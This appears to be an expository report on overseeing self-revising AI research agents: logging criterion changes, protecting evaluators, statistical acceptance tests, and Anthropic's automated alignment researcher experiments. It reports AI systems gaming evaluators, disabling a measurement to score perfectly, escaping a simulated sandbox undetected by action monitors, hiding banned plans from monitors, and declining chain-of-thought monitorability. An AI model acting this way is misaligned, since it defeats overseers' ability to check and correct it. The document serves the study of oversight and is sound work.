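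A model's explanations can still help predict its behavior. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measures this by asking a second model to predict the first one's answers to slightly altered questions, with and without the first model's explanation. For example, if the second model predicts 70 percent correctly without the explanation and 78 percent with it, the explanation adds 8 percentage points. The study concludes that explanations do improve predictions. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to name a small edit to a text that would change their own verdict on it, and larger models' edits worked far more often. Both results are averages over short tasks, so a particular explanation in a long project could still be wrong.

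Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, in a text called a chain of thought. In 2025, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues recommended in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that this text be monitored for signs of intended misbehaviour, but warned that the opportunity might be fragile. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* offered some reassurance, since a model that can't control this text will find it hard to hide anything in it.

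*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) compiles developers' disclosures, and the evidence from late 2026 is less reassuring. OpenAI reported a substantial decrease in how well GPT-6 Astra can be monitored through its chain of thought. Google DeepMind described Gemini 4 Argon as more challenging to monitor than its earlier models, though it still found the reasoning legible and informative. Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models. None of the three publishes all five indicators that Davies and Bearman consider necessary, and most of the published figures come from the developers' own private tests.

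Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also concludes, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. According to institute figures reported by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any steps. The best earlier model had managed problems of about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving a topic out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI expects the trend to continue as models grow.

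Weighing four experiments takes a person much less than 40 minutes. An agent could probably do it without writing anything down, so a missing or tidy explanation in its reasoning is weak evidence of how it chose. A team should therefore treat the "reason given" field as a hypothesis about why the agent changed the criterion, although none of this shows that research agents hide their reasons.

### Testing reasons against choices

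Luo and colleagues changed one input, the test score, and saw the choice of experiment change, so they did not have to ask the system why it preferred an experiment. A team can test a criterion revision the same way if it has saved the agent's state.

Suppose the sycophancy team starts 20 copies of the agent from day seven with the crash reports in their history, and 20 more whose history shows those four runs still waiting to start. If 17 of the first group and 5 of the second choose B, the crashes explain most of the switch. If 17 of the first group and 16 of the second choose B, the agent was moving towards easy experiments anyway, and the crashes were a pretext or a coincidence. The team could then vary something else, such as the order of the list or the number of easy experiments already in the history.

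This method finds only the causes that someone thinks to vary, and each test takes many runs. The agent may also notice that its history has been altered. According to 凤凰网, AISI found that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether they are monitored.

Records of actions are weaker evidence when an agent is trying to avoid notice. In another AISI test, models tried to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can do, while a monitor tracked only their actions. In the least protected setup, 45 percent of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. The Mythos model was a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and it refused to try in 64 percent of the trials. A reviewer who has time to replay a research decision has an easier job than a live monitor, but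 the result suggests that reviewers should not rely on actions alone.

### Where records fall short

The runs that Siow and colleagues collected had a median of 185 tool calls, and the longest had 2,816. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) describes evaluators who spent hours going through the code and logs of an earlier system, The AI Scientist, to work out what it had really optimised, which took nearly as much effort as doing the research. The paper therefore calls an agent auditable only if checking a claim takes far less effort than producing it. Yin and colleagues suggest brief entries for most items and full detail for a few. Changes to a written criterion should get full detail because they are rare compared with tool calls and affect everything that follows.

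When an agent's context fills up, its software usually replaces the older part with a summary. "Three of four runs of A crashed for lack of memory" can become "A is not feasible", and the agent then treats a fixable fault as a permanent limit. Kirgis and colleagues blamed such losses of detail for their agents' lapses in following instructions. An entry written when the criterion changes and stored outside the context avoids this, provided the agent or a reviewer rereads it.

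**Editable logs.** An agent that can write to its log may also be able to rewrite it. Yin and colleagues recommend a log that only accepts additions, protected by a hash chain. Each entry includes a short code computed from the previous entry, so if someone alters an old entry, the code in the next one no longer matches. An agent with full control of the file could recompute every code, so someone else has to keep a copy of the latest one. If the team has to remove private data, the log should still show that an entry existed, so that readers can tell hidden evidence from missing evidence. The chain can't detect an entry that was false when the agent wrote it.

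A log of changes to criteria can't capture a criterion that was never written down. Agent Laboratory tended to prefer the first four datasets in its list, but it had no written rule to do so, and even a perfect log of its edits would have missed theSpreference. Luo and colleagues found it by running the system about a thousand times with the list in different orders. Organon's selection log revealed a broken rule only because there was a written rule to compare the log with.

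A team can create the missing entries on a schedule. Every week, it gives the current notes to a fresh copy of the agent, asks it to choose between the same 30 pairs of possible experiments in shuffled order, and saves the choices with the exact model version. If the agent preferred the more informative experiment in 22 pairs in the first week and in 11 in the fifth, something has changed, and the team knows which weeks of the log to read. The agent under study should not see the answers, or it may start to repeat them. The test can also miss a new habit, because the 30 pairs cover only the preferences that the team thought to include.

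## Which parts of the system to hold fixed

A good log helps a team find a harmful revision after it happens. The team can also decide in advance which revisions to allow. For each part of the system (the goal, the evaluator, the exploration criterion and the update rule), the team can forbid changes, require approval for them, or leave them to the agent.

| Part | Fixed | Changeable with approval | Free |
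|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned goal | Stops the agent from swapping the question, but keeps a badly posed one | Lets people correct the question, if they have time to consider the agent's objections | Lets the agent reframe a poor question or drop a hard one |
| Evaluator | Keeps scores comparable, along with any flaw in them | Allows repairs, but old results need new scores | Allows quick repairs, but lets the agent make the test easier |
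| Exploration criterion | Prevents drift, but preserves a bad first ranking | Shows people each change, but delays the work | Lets the agent adapt quickly, with a risk of drift |
| Update rule | Makes later revisions predictable, even if the rule is poor | Allows a better rule, though its effects are hard to judge in advance | Lets the agent learn how to revise, and remove limits on its own revisions |

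These choices depend on each other. If the sycophancy agent may not change any weight by more than 0.05 a week but may rewrite its update rule, it can delete that limit and set the weights as it likes. The update rule therefore needs at least as much protection as the criterion. Lenat had a similar problem with Eurisko and eventually added a small layer of code that the program could not modify.

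Approval can come from a person or from a test that every change must pass. The strictest proposed test requires a mathematical proof that the change will help.

### Proof of benefit

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a theoretical program that may rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that decides on rewrites. It starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its initial code, what its designers know about the environment, and a utility function, such as its expected total reward over its remaining lifetime. One part of the program acts on the environment while another searches for proofs. The program switches to a new version only when it has proved that switching now gives higher utility than keeping the current code.

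A system that leaves its code unchanged keeps searching and might find a better rewrite later. A proof that a change is better than leaving the code alone therefore shows that changing now is better than waiting for an alternative, which is a much stronger result than a higher test score.

The drawback is that the program must ignore every improvement it can't prove. Gödel's theorems imply that it can never prove some true statements, though a real machine would run out of time and memory long before that mattered. To prove that experiment A deserves more weight than experiment B, the sycophancy agent would need axioms about what the experiments are likely to show, and the team is running them because it doesn't know. The axioms can include probabilities, so uncertainty alone doesn't rule out a proof. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) write in *Statistical Gödel Machines* that the difficulty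 is obtaining a good enough model and then the proof itself.

A proof also protects only the utility function as written. If that function rewards the number of wordings tested, the program may correctly prove that it should test more wordings.

### A benchmark test

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the proof with an experiment. Their system is a coding agent that edits its own code, though not the language model it runs on. At each step, the system picks an earlier version of the agent from an archive, favouring versions with high scores and few direct descendants. That version reads the logs of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and adds it to its code. The system tests the new version on ten programming tasks, and on more if it does well. Any version that can still run and edit code joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

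After 80 steps, the best agent solved 50 percent of a sample of real software problems, up from 20 percent at the start. Two of its ancestors had scored lower than their own parents, so a rule that required improvement at every step would have ended this line of descent. When the researchers removed the archive and always built on the latest working version, a single bad edit made later progress harder. The agent did not control the archive or the rule for choosing from it.

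Any change can be tested on a benchmark, whereas useful proofs are almost never available. But a benchmark measures only part of what people want, and in a side experiment one version earned a perfect score by disabling the measurement instead of fixing the fault. Zhang and colleagues also assume that an agent that gets better at coding tasks gets better at improving its own code. This is reasonable for a coding agent, but a research agent's benchmark score has no similar connection to its judgement about which questions matter.

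### How chance looks like progress

Benchmark scores are noisy, so an agent that tries many changes will find some that score well by luck. Suppose it tries 100 equally good methods, and each score includes independent, normally distributed noise. On average, the highest score will be 2.51 standard deviations of the noise above that method's true performance.

If every method truly solves half the problems on a 40-problem test, the standard deviation of a score is

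√(0.5 × 0.5 / 40) = 0.079,

or 7.9 percentage points. The best method will seem to solve about 70 percent. With 640 problems it would seem to solve about 55 percent. The number of methods matters less than the size of the test, since the best of ten is 1.54 standard deviations too high on average and the best of 1,000 is 3.24. The effect is also smaller if the methods tend to fail on the same problems, because their scores then rise and fall together.

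Many self-revising agents keep any change that raises their score on a small test. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) examines the effect of this practice on small language models that rewrite their own instructions for solving arithmetic problems. The models used 40 problems to decide which changes to keep, and the changes were then checked on a separate set of 120. When no large improvement was available, the models still accepted 13 to 21 changes per run. Between 72 and 100 percent of these were not improvements, and the weakest model ended 4.9 points worse than it started.

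### Betting on a change

ZayxShawn's alternative compares the old and new versions on the same problems and ignores those where both succeed or both fail. The test starts with a wealth of 1 and bets half of its current wealth on the new version each time the two differ. A win, where the new version is right, multiplies the wealth by 1.5, and a loss halves it. The agent adopts the new version once the wealth reaches 20, which takes eight wins in a row, or ten wins if there is one loss. If the problems run out first, the agent keeps the old version.

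If the new version is no better than the old one, each bet is fair at best, so the expected wealth never rises above 1. The chance of ever reaching 20 is therefore at most 1 in 20. This holds even if the agent checks the wealth after every problem and stops as soon as the result is favorable, a practice that would invalidate an ordinary significance test.

With this betting rule, the models accepted fewer than one change per run when there was no large improvement to find. When ZayxShawn planted one large improvement among the proposals, they accepted it and nothing else. But a simpler paired test with a fixed number of problems did about as well, and each setting had only three to five runs. The betting rule also misses some small gains. In one experiment, it captured 14 points of a possible 18-point improvement.

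The guarantee covers one change at a time. An agent that tests 100 useless changes could still accept five of them on average. Wu and colleagues therefore give the whole project an error budget δ and divide it among the attempts. One of their schedules allows the kth attempt an error rate of

α_k = δ / (k(k + 1)).

These rates never add up to more than δ, however long the project lasts. If each attempt also uses valid new evidence, the chance of ever accepting a change that is not an improvement is at most δ. With δ at 0.05, the rate is 0.025 for the first attempt, 0.0083 for the second and 0.00045 for the tenth. In the betting version, the wealth must reach 40, 120 and 2,200 for these attempts, which takes 10, 12 and 19 straight wins.

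An older agent therefore needs much stronger evidence. In one of Wu and colleagues' models, a test had a 29 percent chance of detecting a modest improvement at an error rate of 0.05, but less than a 5 percent chance at the rate allowed for the tenth attempt. They also prove that if there is a limit to how strong the evidence from one attempt can be, the expected number of accepted changes is finite even if the project never ends.

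In one of their experiments, a numerical task, an agent that relied on eight quick comparisons accepted at least one useless or harmful change in 76.5 percent of runs. With the budget, this happened in none of 2,000 runs, but the agent needed about nine times as many comparisons, and its final success rate rose only from 75.8 to 77.7 percent. Testing each change separately at 5 percent did just as well and used fewer comparisons. In other simulations, the budget prevented more errors than separate tests, but nearly all of the errors it prevented involved accepting changes that had no effect, and the agent also missed more real improvements.

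They also tried the method on an image classifier. The method accepted a training change that raised accuracy by 12 points, then rejected another whose apparent gain of 0.4 points disappeared on the confirmation data. Two decisions are too few to show how often the method errs in real training.

*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) builds on this budget in a larger agent system, which runs the old and new versions side by side on the same tasks and deducts from the budget for each decision.

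All these guarantees depend on parts that the agent can't change. Wu and colleagues put the evaluator, the confirmation data, the test and the record of budget use in a protected layer. They point out that evidence gathered under one evaluator can't justify replacing it with another, and that no error budget can repair a badly chosen objective.

### Why a fixed evaluator wears out

An agent that uses each score to choose its next change gradually adapts to the particular examples in the test, because every score contains some information about them. The scores can therefore become unreliable even when the evaluator's code is protected.

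Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed that a useless rule can look accurate on a holdout set, which is data kept back for checking, if the same set was used to build the rule. They generated data with 10,000 attributes of pure noise and random labels. A simulated analyst picked attributes that seemed related to the labels in both the training data and the holdout set, then combined 500 of them into one rule. The rule scored over 63 percent on the holdout set, although its true accuracy was 50 percent. Each attribute had only a tiny chance relationship with the labels, but the analyst had selected attributes whose relationships pointed the same way in both sets, and together they looked like a real pattern.

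Dwork and colleagues proposed a reusable holdout, a procedure through which an analyst or agent queries the data. The agent asks for an average, such as a model's accuracy, and the procedure computes it on both the training data and the holdout set. If the two figures differ by less than a slightly randomised threshold, the procedure returns the training figure, so the agent learns only that the two roughly agree. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout figure with some random noise added and deducts one unit from a fixed budget. Once the budget is used up, it gives no more answers. The noise limits how much any single example can influence what the agent learns.

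The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − β, every answer is within τ of the true value until the budget runs out. Leaving out constants and some slowly growing terms, the holdout set needs about

n ≈ √B × ln(m/β) / τ²

examples, where m is the number of questions and B is the number of times the agent may overfit the training data. Because m appears only inside a logarithm, the agent can ask an enormous number of questions as long as its training results usually hold up. The limit on B is tighter, since B must grow more slowly than n². *The Generic Holdout* (2018) names this limit on bad hypotheses as a weakness of the method. In the experiment with random labels, the reusable holdout prevented the false 63 percent, though with looser settings than the proof requires.

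The method works for averages over independent examples from one unchanging source. The sycophancy team could use it to protect an estimate of how often a model gives in to false beliefs, but not to check whether an explanation of that behaviour is correct.

Ordinary research also seems to overfit to a test much more slowly than the worst case suggests. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) compared choosing a model's settings on the test data with choosing them on separate validation data. Across 36,000 trained models, it found some overfitting in all 40 combinations of model and benchmark. But the overall effect was far smaller than the theory allows, and on two image benchmarks both methods chose the same settings in more than 40 percent of runs. These searches were random, however, and an agent that studies each result before choosing what to try next could overfit faster.

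In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) tested research agents that do choose this way. On eight machine-learning tasks, the agents overfitted little when told to try a range of approaches, but they overfitted reliably when told to maximise the validation score by any means and given access to the validation data. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10 percent better than the result on data the agents had never used. The instructions and access therefore mattered more than the number of times an agent consulted the evaluator.

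Bertran and colleagues also tried a simple safeguard, in which the evaluator tells the agent only whether a new model beats the best so far. Agents did at least as well with this one-bit answer as with full scores. The researchers can also calculate how far off the evaluator's own figures could be. With 5,000 validation examples and up to 50 submissions, the error is at most about 2.4 percentage points for the first model and 4.7 points for the seventh improvement, with 95 percent confidence. A team could use this safeguard without explaining the statistics to the agent.

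Even so, errors in the evaluation can lead to a much worse final choice when many candidates compete. *AIRA_2* (2026) cites experiments in which research agents' medal rate in machine-learning competitions would have been 9 to 13 percentage points higher if they had picked their final entries by hidden test score instead of validation score. The causes include overfitting, bugs that inflate scores, and agents that game the scores they report.

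### Replacing the evaluator safely

A fixed evaluator can also become too easy. *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026) describes agents that improve at writing mathematical proofs, which the program Lean checks. With a fixed set of 76 practice problems, the agents soon solved most of the ones they could, and after that, selection mainly favored changes that didn't make them worse. The best two agents solved 32.0 and 26.6 percent of a separate set of test problems. When the practice problems were made harder as the agents improved, the best agent solved 45.1 percent. Lean stayed fixed throughout, so the agents could not get an invalid proof accepted.

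*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) lets the evaluator evolve. The system divides a search into periods and keeps the evaluator fixed within each one. During each period, it tests possible replacements against a fixed set of human judgements or other known answers. At the end of the period, a replacement takes over only if it does better on that set than the current evaluator. The system then erases every score that depended on the old evaluator, since mixing scores from two evaluators would make the ranking meaningless.

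On software tasks, the resulting agent passed 82.1 percent of held-out tests, compared with 75.0 percent for a search with a fixed evaluator. The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of changing the evaluator, because the system also had an AI code reviewer that the other search lacked. For scientific papers, the share accepted by a panel of AI reviewers rose from 21.8 to 40.5 percent. No human judged the papers, and one of the four reviewers came from the system itself.

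*VeriEvolve* (2026) reviews several such systems and finds that each still checks new evaluators against something external, such as a formal verifier, known answers or human judgement. The team therefore has two evaluators, one that may change and a slower one that checks those changes. The second can also become less reliable if the system consults it at the end of every period, but this happens more slowly because the system uses it less often. Keeping the evaluator fixed may also reduce performance only slightly. In *Verify by Doing* (2026), freezing the evaluator's instructions lowered average performance by 1.6 percentage points on one benchmark.

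### Slowing changes down and undoing them

Acceptance tests need a good measure, but a team without one can still limit how fast and how far the criterion moves. If no weight may change by more than 0.05 a week, the sycophancy agent needs eight weeks to raise the weight on ease from 0.2 to 0.6, which gives the team time to notice the change.

Small losses add up, so a limit on each step is not enough. If each accepted change is allowed to make the work up to 1 percent worse, 20 changes can make it 18 percent worse. Wu and colleagues point to earlier research on medical prediction software, which calls this gradual decline bio-creep. The remedy is to compare each version with the last one that people approved as well as with the one just before it. The team might require a review whenever any weight differs from its last approved value by more than 0.15.

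A team can also limit how much of the system a single change may alter. *SafeEvolve* (2026) changes one component at a time, tests the old and new versions on the same tasks, and stores each accepted change with its evidence and the information needed to reverse it. This makes the cause of a drop in performance easier to find. But it also rejects changes that help only in combination, such as a new way of rating information that also needs a new weight. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) instead proposes requiring each change to improve validation results by a set margin and capping the complexity of the models the agent can reach. The paper shows that without such a cap, an agent can lose the guarantee that success on its data will carry over to new data.

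Saved versions of the criterion make mistakes less damaging, but restoring an old version doesn't recover the time and computing already used. The notes the agent wrote under the bad criterion also remain. If the agent wrote that experiment A is not feasible, it may avoid A even under the old criterion. A rollback should therefore also restore the notes from the same date and keep the later results in a separate file for someone to check.

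**Minimum commitment.** Some limits, such as Station's commitment rule, apply to the agent's projects rather than its criterion. Suppose a sound direction has a 30 percent chance of giving an encouraging result on any day. An agent that gives up after two discouraging days will abandon it 49 percent of the time, while one that waits seven days will abandon it 8 percent of the time. However, the longer wait adds five days to every hopeless direction. A team can reduce this lost time by writing down in advance which results would justify leaving early, such as proof that a necessary dataset doesn't exist.

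**Human approval.** People can consider things that no test measures, such as whether a new question is still worth asking, but their time is limited. A reviewer who has five hours a week and needs half an hour to judge a revision properly can handle ten a week. If the agents propose 50, the reviewer has to either give each one six minutes or leave 40 waiting. Fifty is a realistic number, since Organon typically made 11 revisions in a run and a team might run several such agents at once.

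A reviewer who is short of time may start to approve everything. The team would then have a record of approval without the informed acceptance that separates a change of plan from drift. SAGA's three modes let a team choose how much to review, but the choice applies to the whole run. Matching the review to the change would make more sense. People could examine every change to the goal, evaluator or update rule, but only those changes to the criterion that alter which experiments come first. A statistical test can also remove most of the noise before a person sees it. In ZayxShawn's experiments, it would have cut the number of changes to review from 13–21 per run to fewer than one. Reviewers could also check a random sample of the minor changes, so that the agent can't avoid all scrutiny by keeping its changes small.

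### The case against tight limits

A fixed criterion can waste as much research as a drifting one. In the puzzle search, one badly chosen fixed objective stopped all progress, and fixed workflows slowed Anthropic's research agents. Strict acceptance tests can make this worse over time. A team can see the damage from an accepted mistake but not from a rejected improvement, so if it watches only for mistakes, it will keep making the test stricter.

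One reply is that the limits don't have to cover everything. Organon, for example, combines a fixed score with a free search procedure. The agent can also try a rejected criterion on a small part of the budget. The Darwin Gödel Machine did something similar by keeping versions in its archive that had scored lower than their parents. The sycophancy team might let the agent use a tenth of its computing on whatever it chooses, as long as the results can't change the main criterion without approval.

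How tight the limits should be depends mainly on how quickly the team can detect drift. In a 100-day project with a 30 percent chance that the first criterion is bad enough to waste 50 days, keeping that criterion fixed wastes 15 days on average. Suppose that an agent free to revise it would always repair a bad criterion at once, but would have a 20 percent chance of drifting on day 20 and wasting the remaining 80 days. The average loss would be about the same, at 16 days. If a weekly review always catches the drift and restores the old criterion, the average loss falls to at most 1.4 days plus the reviewers' time, and letting the agent revise is clearly better. If there is a 50 percent chance that the reviews never catch the drift, the average loss is up to 8.7 days.

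These numbers are invented, and they are optimistic about the agent, which might fail to repair a bad criterion or make it worse. They still illustrate why the best policy differs between projects. Where a trustworthy score exists, a team can detect drift early, so it can leave the agent free to revise the criterion. Where none exists, reviews miss more drift, which is a reason for tighter limits. But people are also least able to write a good criterion at the start of those projects.

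## Keeping automated alignment research on target

Alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems behave as intended, often has no reliable way to score results. In 2026 Anthropic ran two large experiments with automated alignment researchers (AARs). It chose problems with measurable results, so the experiments are a good test of how well a metric can keep agents working on the question they were given.

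### Learning from a weaker teacher

Anthropic announced the first experiment in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), and Wen, Qiu and colleagues described it in detail in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. The agents had to find out how to train a strong model using only labels from a weaker one, as a stand-in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The weak teacher was a language model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student had 4 billion. In the main task, a model picks the better of two chatbot replies. The student learns to do this from examples labeled by the teacher, and some of those labels are wrong.

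The measure of success is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (s − w) / (c − w),

where w is the teacher's accuracy, s is the student's accuracy after training without correct labels, and c is the accuracy the student would reach with correct labels. If the teacher gets 60 percent right and correct labels would take the student to 80, a student that reaches 65 has a PGR of 0.25. A student that does no better than its teacher has a PGR of 0.

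Two researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days. They used 800 agent-hours in total and cost about $18,000. The agents had no prescribed workflow and shared findings and code with one another.

The comparison favours the agents, because they could invent methods while the researchers tuned existing ones. The agents could also make unlimited submissions. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this turned the test data into validation data, so the selection effect described earlier inflates the top score. But luck cannot explain the whole gap, since the best method later worked on two other datasets.

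The researchers also compared a team whose agents each began with a different, loosely worded research direction with a team whose agents chose their own. The team with assigned directions improved faster and finished higher. The researchers had Claude sort the ideas into eleven method families and used entropy to track how evenly the ideas were spread across them. Without assigned directions, the agents soon concentrated on a few families, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions.

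In development runs, agents did much worse when given more detailed guidance, in the form of a large pool of specific ideas that the researchers had Claude write in advance. The pool leaned heavily towards self-training, and many ideas that sounded principled failed in practice. Agents committed to these ideas also wasted computing that they would otherwise have redirected after the first bad results. Agents did better when the researchers fixed only the broad part of each agent's exploration criterion and let the agent revise the rest.

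Wen and colleagues give another reason to leave that freedom with a language model. A conventional evolutionary search uses only the score, so it may abandon a direction after one failed run. An agent can read the training log, see that training became unstable, change a setting and try again. The sycophancy agent moved away from experiment A after a few crashes, a mistake that such a diagnosis could have prevented.

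### Exploits and transfer

The agents also raised their scores in ways that did not involve learning from a weak teacher. Some found patterns in the data that revealed the correct labels. Others repeated the training with different random seeds and kept the luckiest result, or worked out test labels from the scores they received. On a coding task, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge. None of the researchers had predicted these exploits, and when they blocked one, the agents found others. Limiting submissions stopped the exploits only when the limit was around ten over hundreds of hours.

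Some of the exploits on mathematics and coding worked even on test data from a different distribution, which is the usual check for them. The researchers therefore used only the chat task for the main search and recommend testing the resulting ideas on entirely new datasets.

The researchers tested two ideas from the chat task on mathematics and coding, adjusting the settings but not the methods. The best idea worked on both. The other worked on mathematics but failed on coding because it relied on the student's guesses before training, which were much worse on coding.

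The researchers then tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The method had a PGR of 0.78 on the small models, but here it improved the result by only 0.5 points, which is within the noise. They suspect that their way of drawing out the model's own opinions was too crude, and they may be right. For now, a high PGR on small models is weak evidence that a method will help a large one.

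### Ten alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reported a broader experiment, in which agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models. These included deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks, which are harmful requests worded to get past a model's safeguards. Five agents worked on each behaviour for up to 48 hours, and each method they proposed got about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor.

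Each failure had three to five public benchmarks with a maximum score of 1. For each benchmark, the evaluator computed the share of the possible improvement that a method had achieved:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline).

A model that goes from 0.5 to 0.9 closes 0.8 of the gap to 1.0. The agents had to maximise the geometric mean of these shares across benchmarks. If a method closes 0.8 of the gap on two benchmarks and 0.1 on a third, the ordinary average is 0.57 but the geometric mean is 0.40. If the third benchmark doesn't improve at all, the geometric mean is zero. This discourages a form of the streetlight effect, in which an agent works on the easy benchmarks and neglects a hard one.

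The agents never saw the test questions. They knew that the researchers would test each winning method on a further benchmark, but were not told which one. The researchers also ran Petri on the selected methods, but only after the search. Petri is an automated audit in which one language model invents situations that might provoke the bad behaviour and a judge scores the result.

The best method for each failure closed between 26 percent (sycophancy) and 96 percent (reward hacking) of the gap, and also improved performance on the hidden benchmark. Tests with Petri showed less bad behaviour in almost every comparison, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

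Chen and colleagues wrote in the PDF version that the methods preserved general capability, but changed this to "largely preserving" in the later web version. The weaker wording is warranted, because an appendix reports that scores on a test of instruction-following fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. The test had only 200 questions, so the check could reject a method only if its score fell by more than roughly 11 to 13 points. Any one of these drops could be due to chance, but a drop in all ten probably isn't.

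### Frozen papers and monitors

Before training a model, each agent had to write a short paper that explained its method, data and motivation. The system froze this paper and later published it beside the result. This is a form of preregistration, but the format doesn't require the agent to list the methods it considered and ranked lower. The papers therefore record the argument for each experiment better than they record changes in the agent's exploration criterion.

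One monitor read the code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model. Another compared the code with the paper. Any edit to the code required new approval.

After each run, another monitor searched the agents' full records, including their written reasoning, for cheating. It found 39 cases among 1,601 trajectories (2.4 percent), which the researchers excluded. In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted the same model, hoping to score higher by chance. In ten, the training data imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight, the agent tried to disguise a banned plan from the reviewing monitor. Some cases fell into more than one of these categories. Only one of the 39 ranked in the top three for the failure it targeted, and none became a reported method.

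The true rate could be higher, because the figure covers only what the monitor detected. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, since Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its reasoning. Chen and colleagues add that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. Siow and colleagues' auditor found breaches in nearly every run it examined, but those agents worked under looser conditions and the auditor also counted misleading reports.

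### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues recruited 28 people with at least a year of experience in AI safety research, each of whom had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. The recruits submitted 30 ideas covering seven failures and had up to eight hours for each. Chen's team implemented the ideas and scored them the same way as the agents' methods.

The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after 6.4 hours of searching on average. But the people could not see a result and try again, while the agents made roughly 150 scored attempts per failure. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison, and note that the highest of 150 noisy scores will be somewhat inflated.

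The size of the agents' lead depends heavily on the comparison. On deception, Anthropic reports that its agents closed 85 percent of the gap, averaged over several runs, while the average human proposal closed 20 percent. This compares the best of many attempts with typical first attempts. Claude's best method did only about 20 percent better than the best human proposal. On most of the seven failures, the agents needed several hours to overtake the best human idea, so much of their advantage probably came from repeated feedback.

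The experiment also tested whether human ideas make good starting points. In 30 runs, the agents began with a researcher's idea, which they had to implement faithfully before they could change or abandon it. In another 30, they chose their own direction. The two groups reached similar scores. Both groups began by reading a survey of the published literature, so human research may still have helped them, but the result suggests that one more idea from a person added little to what they had read.

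### Taste or diversity?

People often object that AARs lack research taste. Wen and colleagues reply that if taste means only choosing directions that turn out well, it is debatable whether research needs taste or just diversity. They point out that a method that estimates the probability that each label is correct may sound elegant and still do worse than a simpler one.

A simple calculation supports the view that many attempts can make up for weaker research taste. Suppose an experienced researcher picks a direction with a 30 percent chance of success, while an agent that picks blindly has a 10 percent chance. If nine agents work in independent directions, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁹, or 61 percent. At about $22 per agent-hour, the price in the April experiment, those nine attempts may cost less than the experienced researcher's judgement. The success of the team with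 assigned directions fits this view, but researchers supplied those directions, so their taste may have contributed. Testing a team with randomly chosen directions would help separate the effect of the researchers' taste from that of making many attempts.

The August results are less favourable to diversity. Across the ten failures, the variety of ideas stayed roughly flat or fell slightly while scores kept rising. The agents also converged on one kind of method for each failure. For sycophancy, 98 percent of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. Some of this convergence was a sensible response to evidence. For two failures, jailbreaks and concealing uncertainty, the agents switched their main training method once the alternative performed better.

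Chen and colleagues also tried to create diversity. For jailbreaks, they gave each of five agents a different human idea and compared these teams with teams that shared one idea or had none. Teams with five ideas started with an entropy of 1.9 bits, and teams with a shared idea started with 1.5. The difference disappeared within about 20 methods. By the second half, all the teams were near 0.4 bits, out of a possible 3, and the extra initial variety had not improved the result.

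It isn't clear why different starting points helped in April but not in August. The August agents had a literature survey that may have led them to the same methods wherever they began, and they were working with a newer model on different problems.

Trying many different directions can replace research taste only when each attempt takes few resources and someone can tell which one succeeded. If each direction takes a month of computing and the team can run only one, the researcher's 30 percent chance of success is better than the agent's 10 percent. If there is no reliable score, nine directions produce nine papers, and someone still needs good judgement to choose between them.

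### The case for measurable tasks

Chen and colleagues consider their task comparatively safe to automate because an objective benchmark, not a fallible person, decides whether a fix works. The argument that such tasks keep agents on target can be set out as follows:

1. A score decides which results count as progress.
2. The score improves only if the work serves the assigned goal.
3. The agent can't tamper with the score or exploit it unnoticed.
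4. So if the agent revises its exploration criterion for the worse, the score will fall or stop improving, and people can notice this without understanding the agent's reasons.

Supporters of automating alignment research don't need every part of it to be measurable. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith is most optimistic about research that people can check through experiments or formal methods. He hopes that a huge amount of this work could help automate the rest safely. *Alignment is not solved* lists areas where progress is already measurable, including weak-to-strong training, measured by performance gap recovered (PGR), and the alignment of production models, measured by automated audits. For other areas, it proposes that people write a scoring guide, let agents optimise against it, and refine it until it is hard to exploit.

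The April agents repeatedly violated the third premise, but the August experiment shows that hidden tests and monitors can make exploits much less useful. The second premise is harder to ensure, because a score can be free of tampering and still measure the wrong thing.

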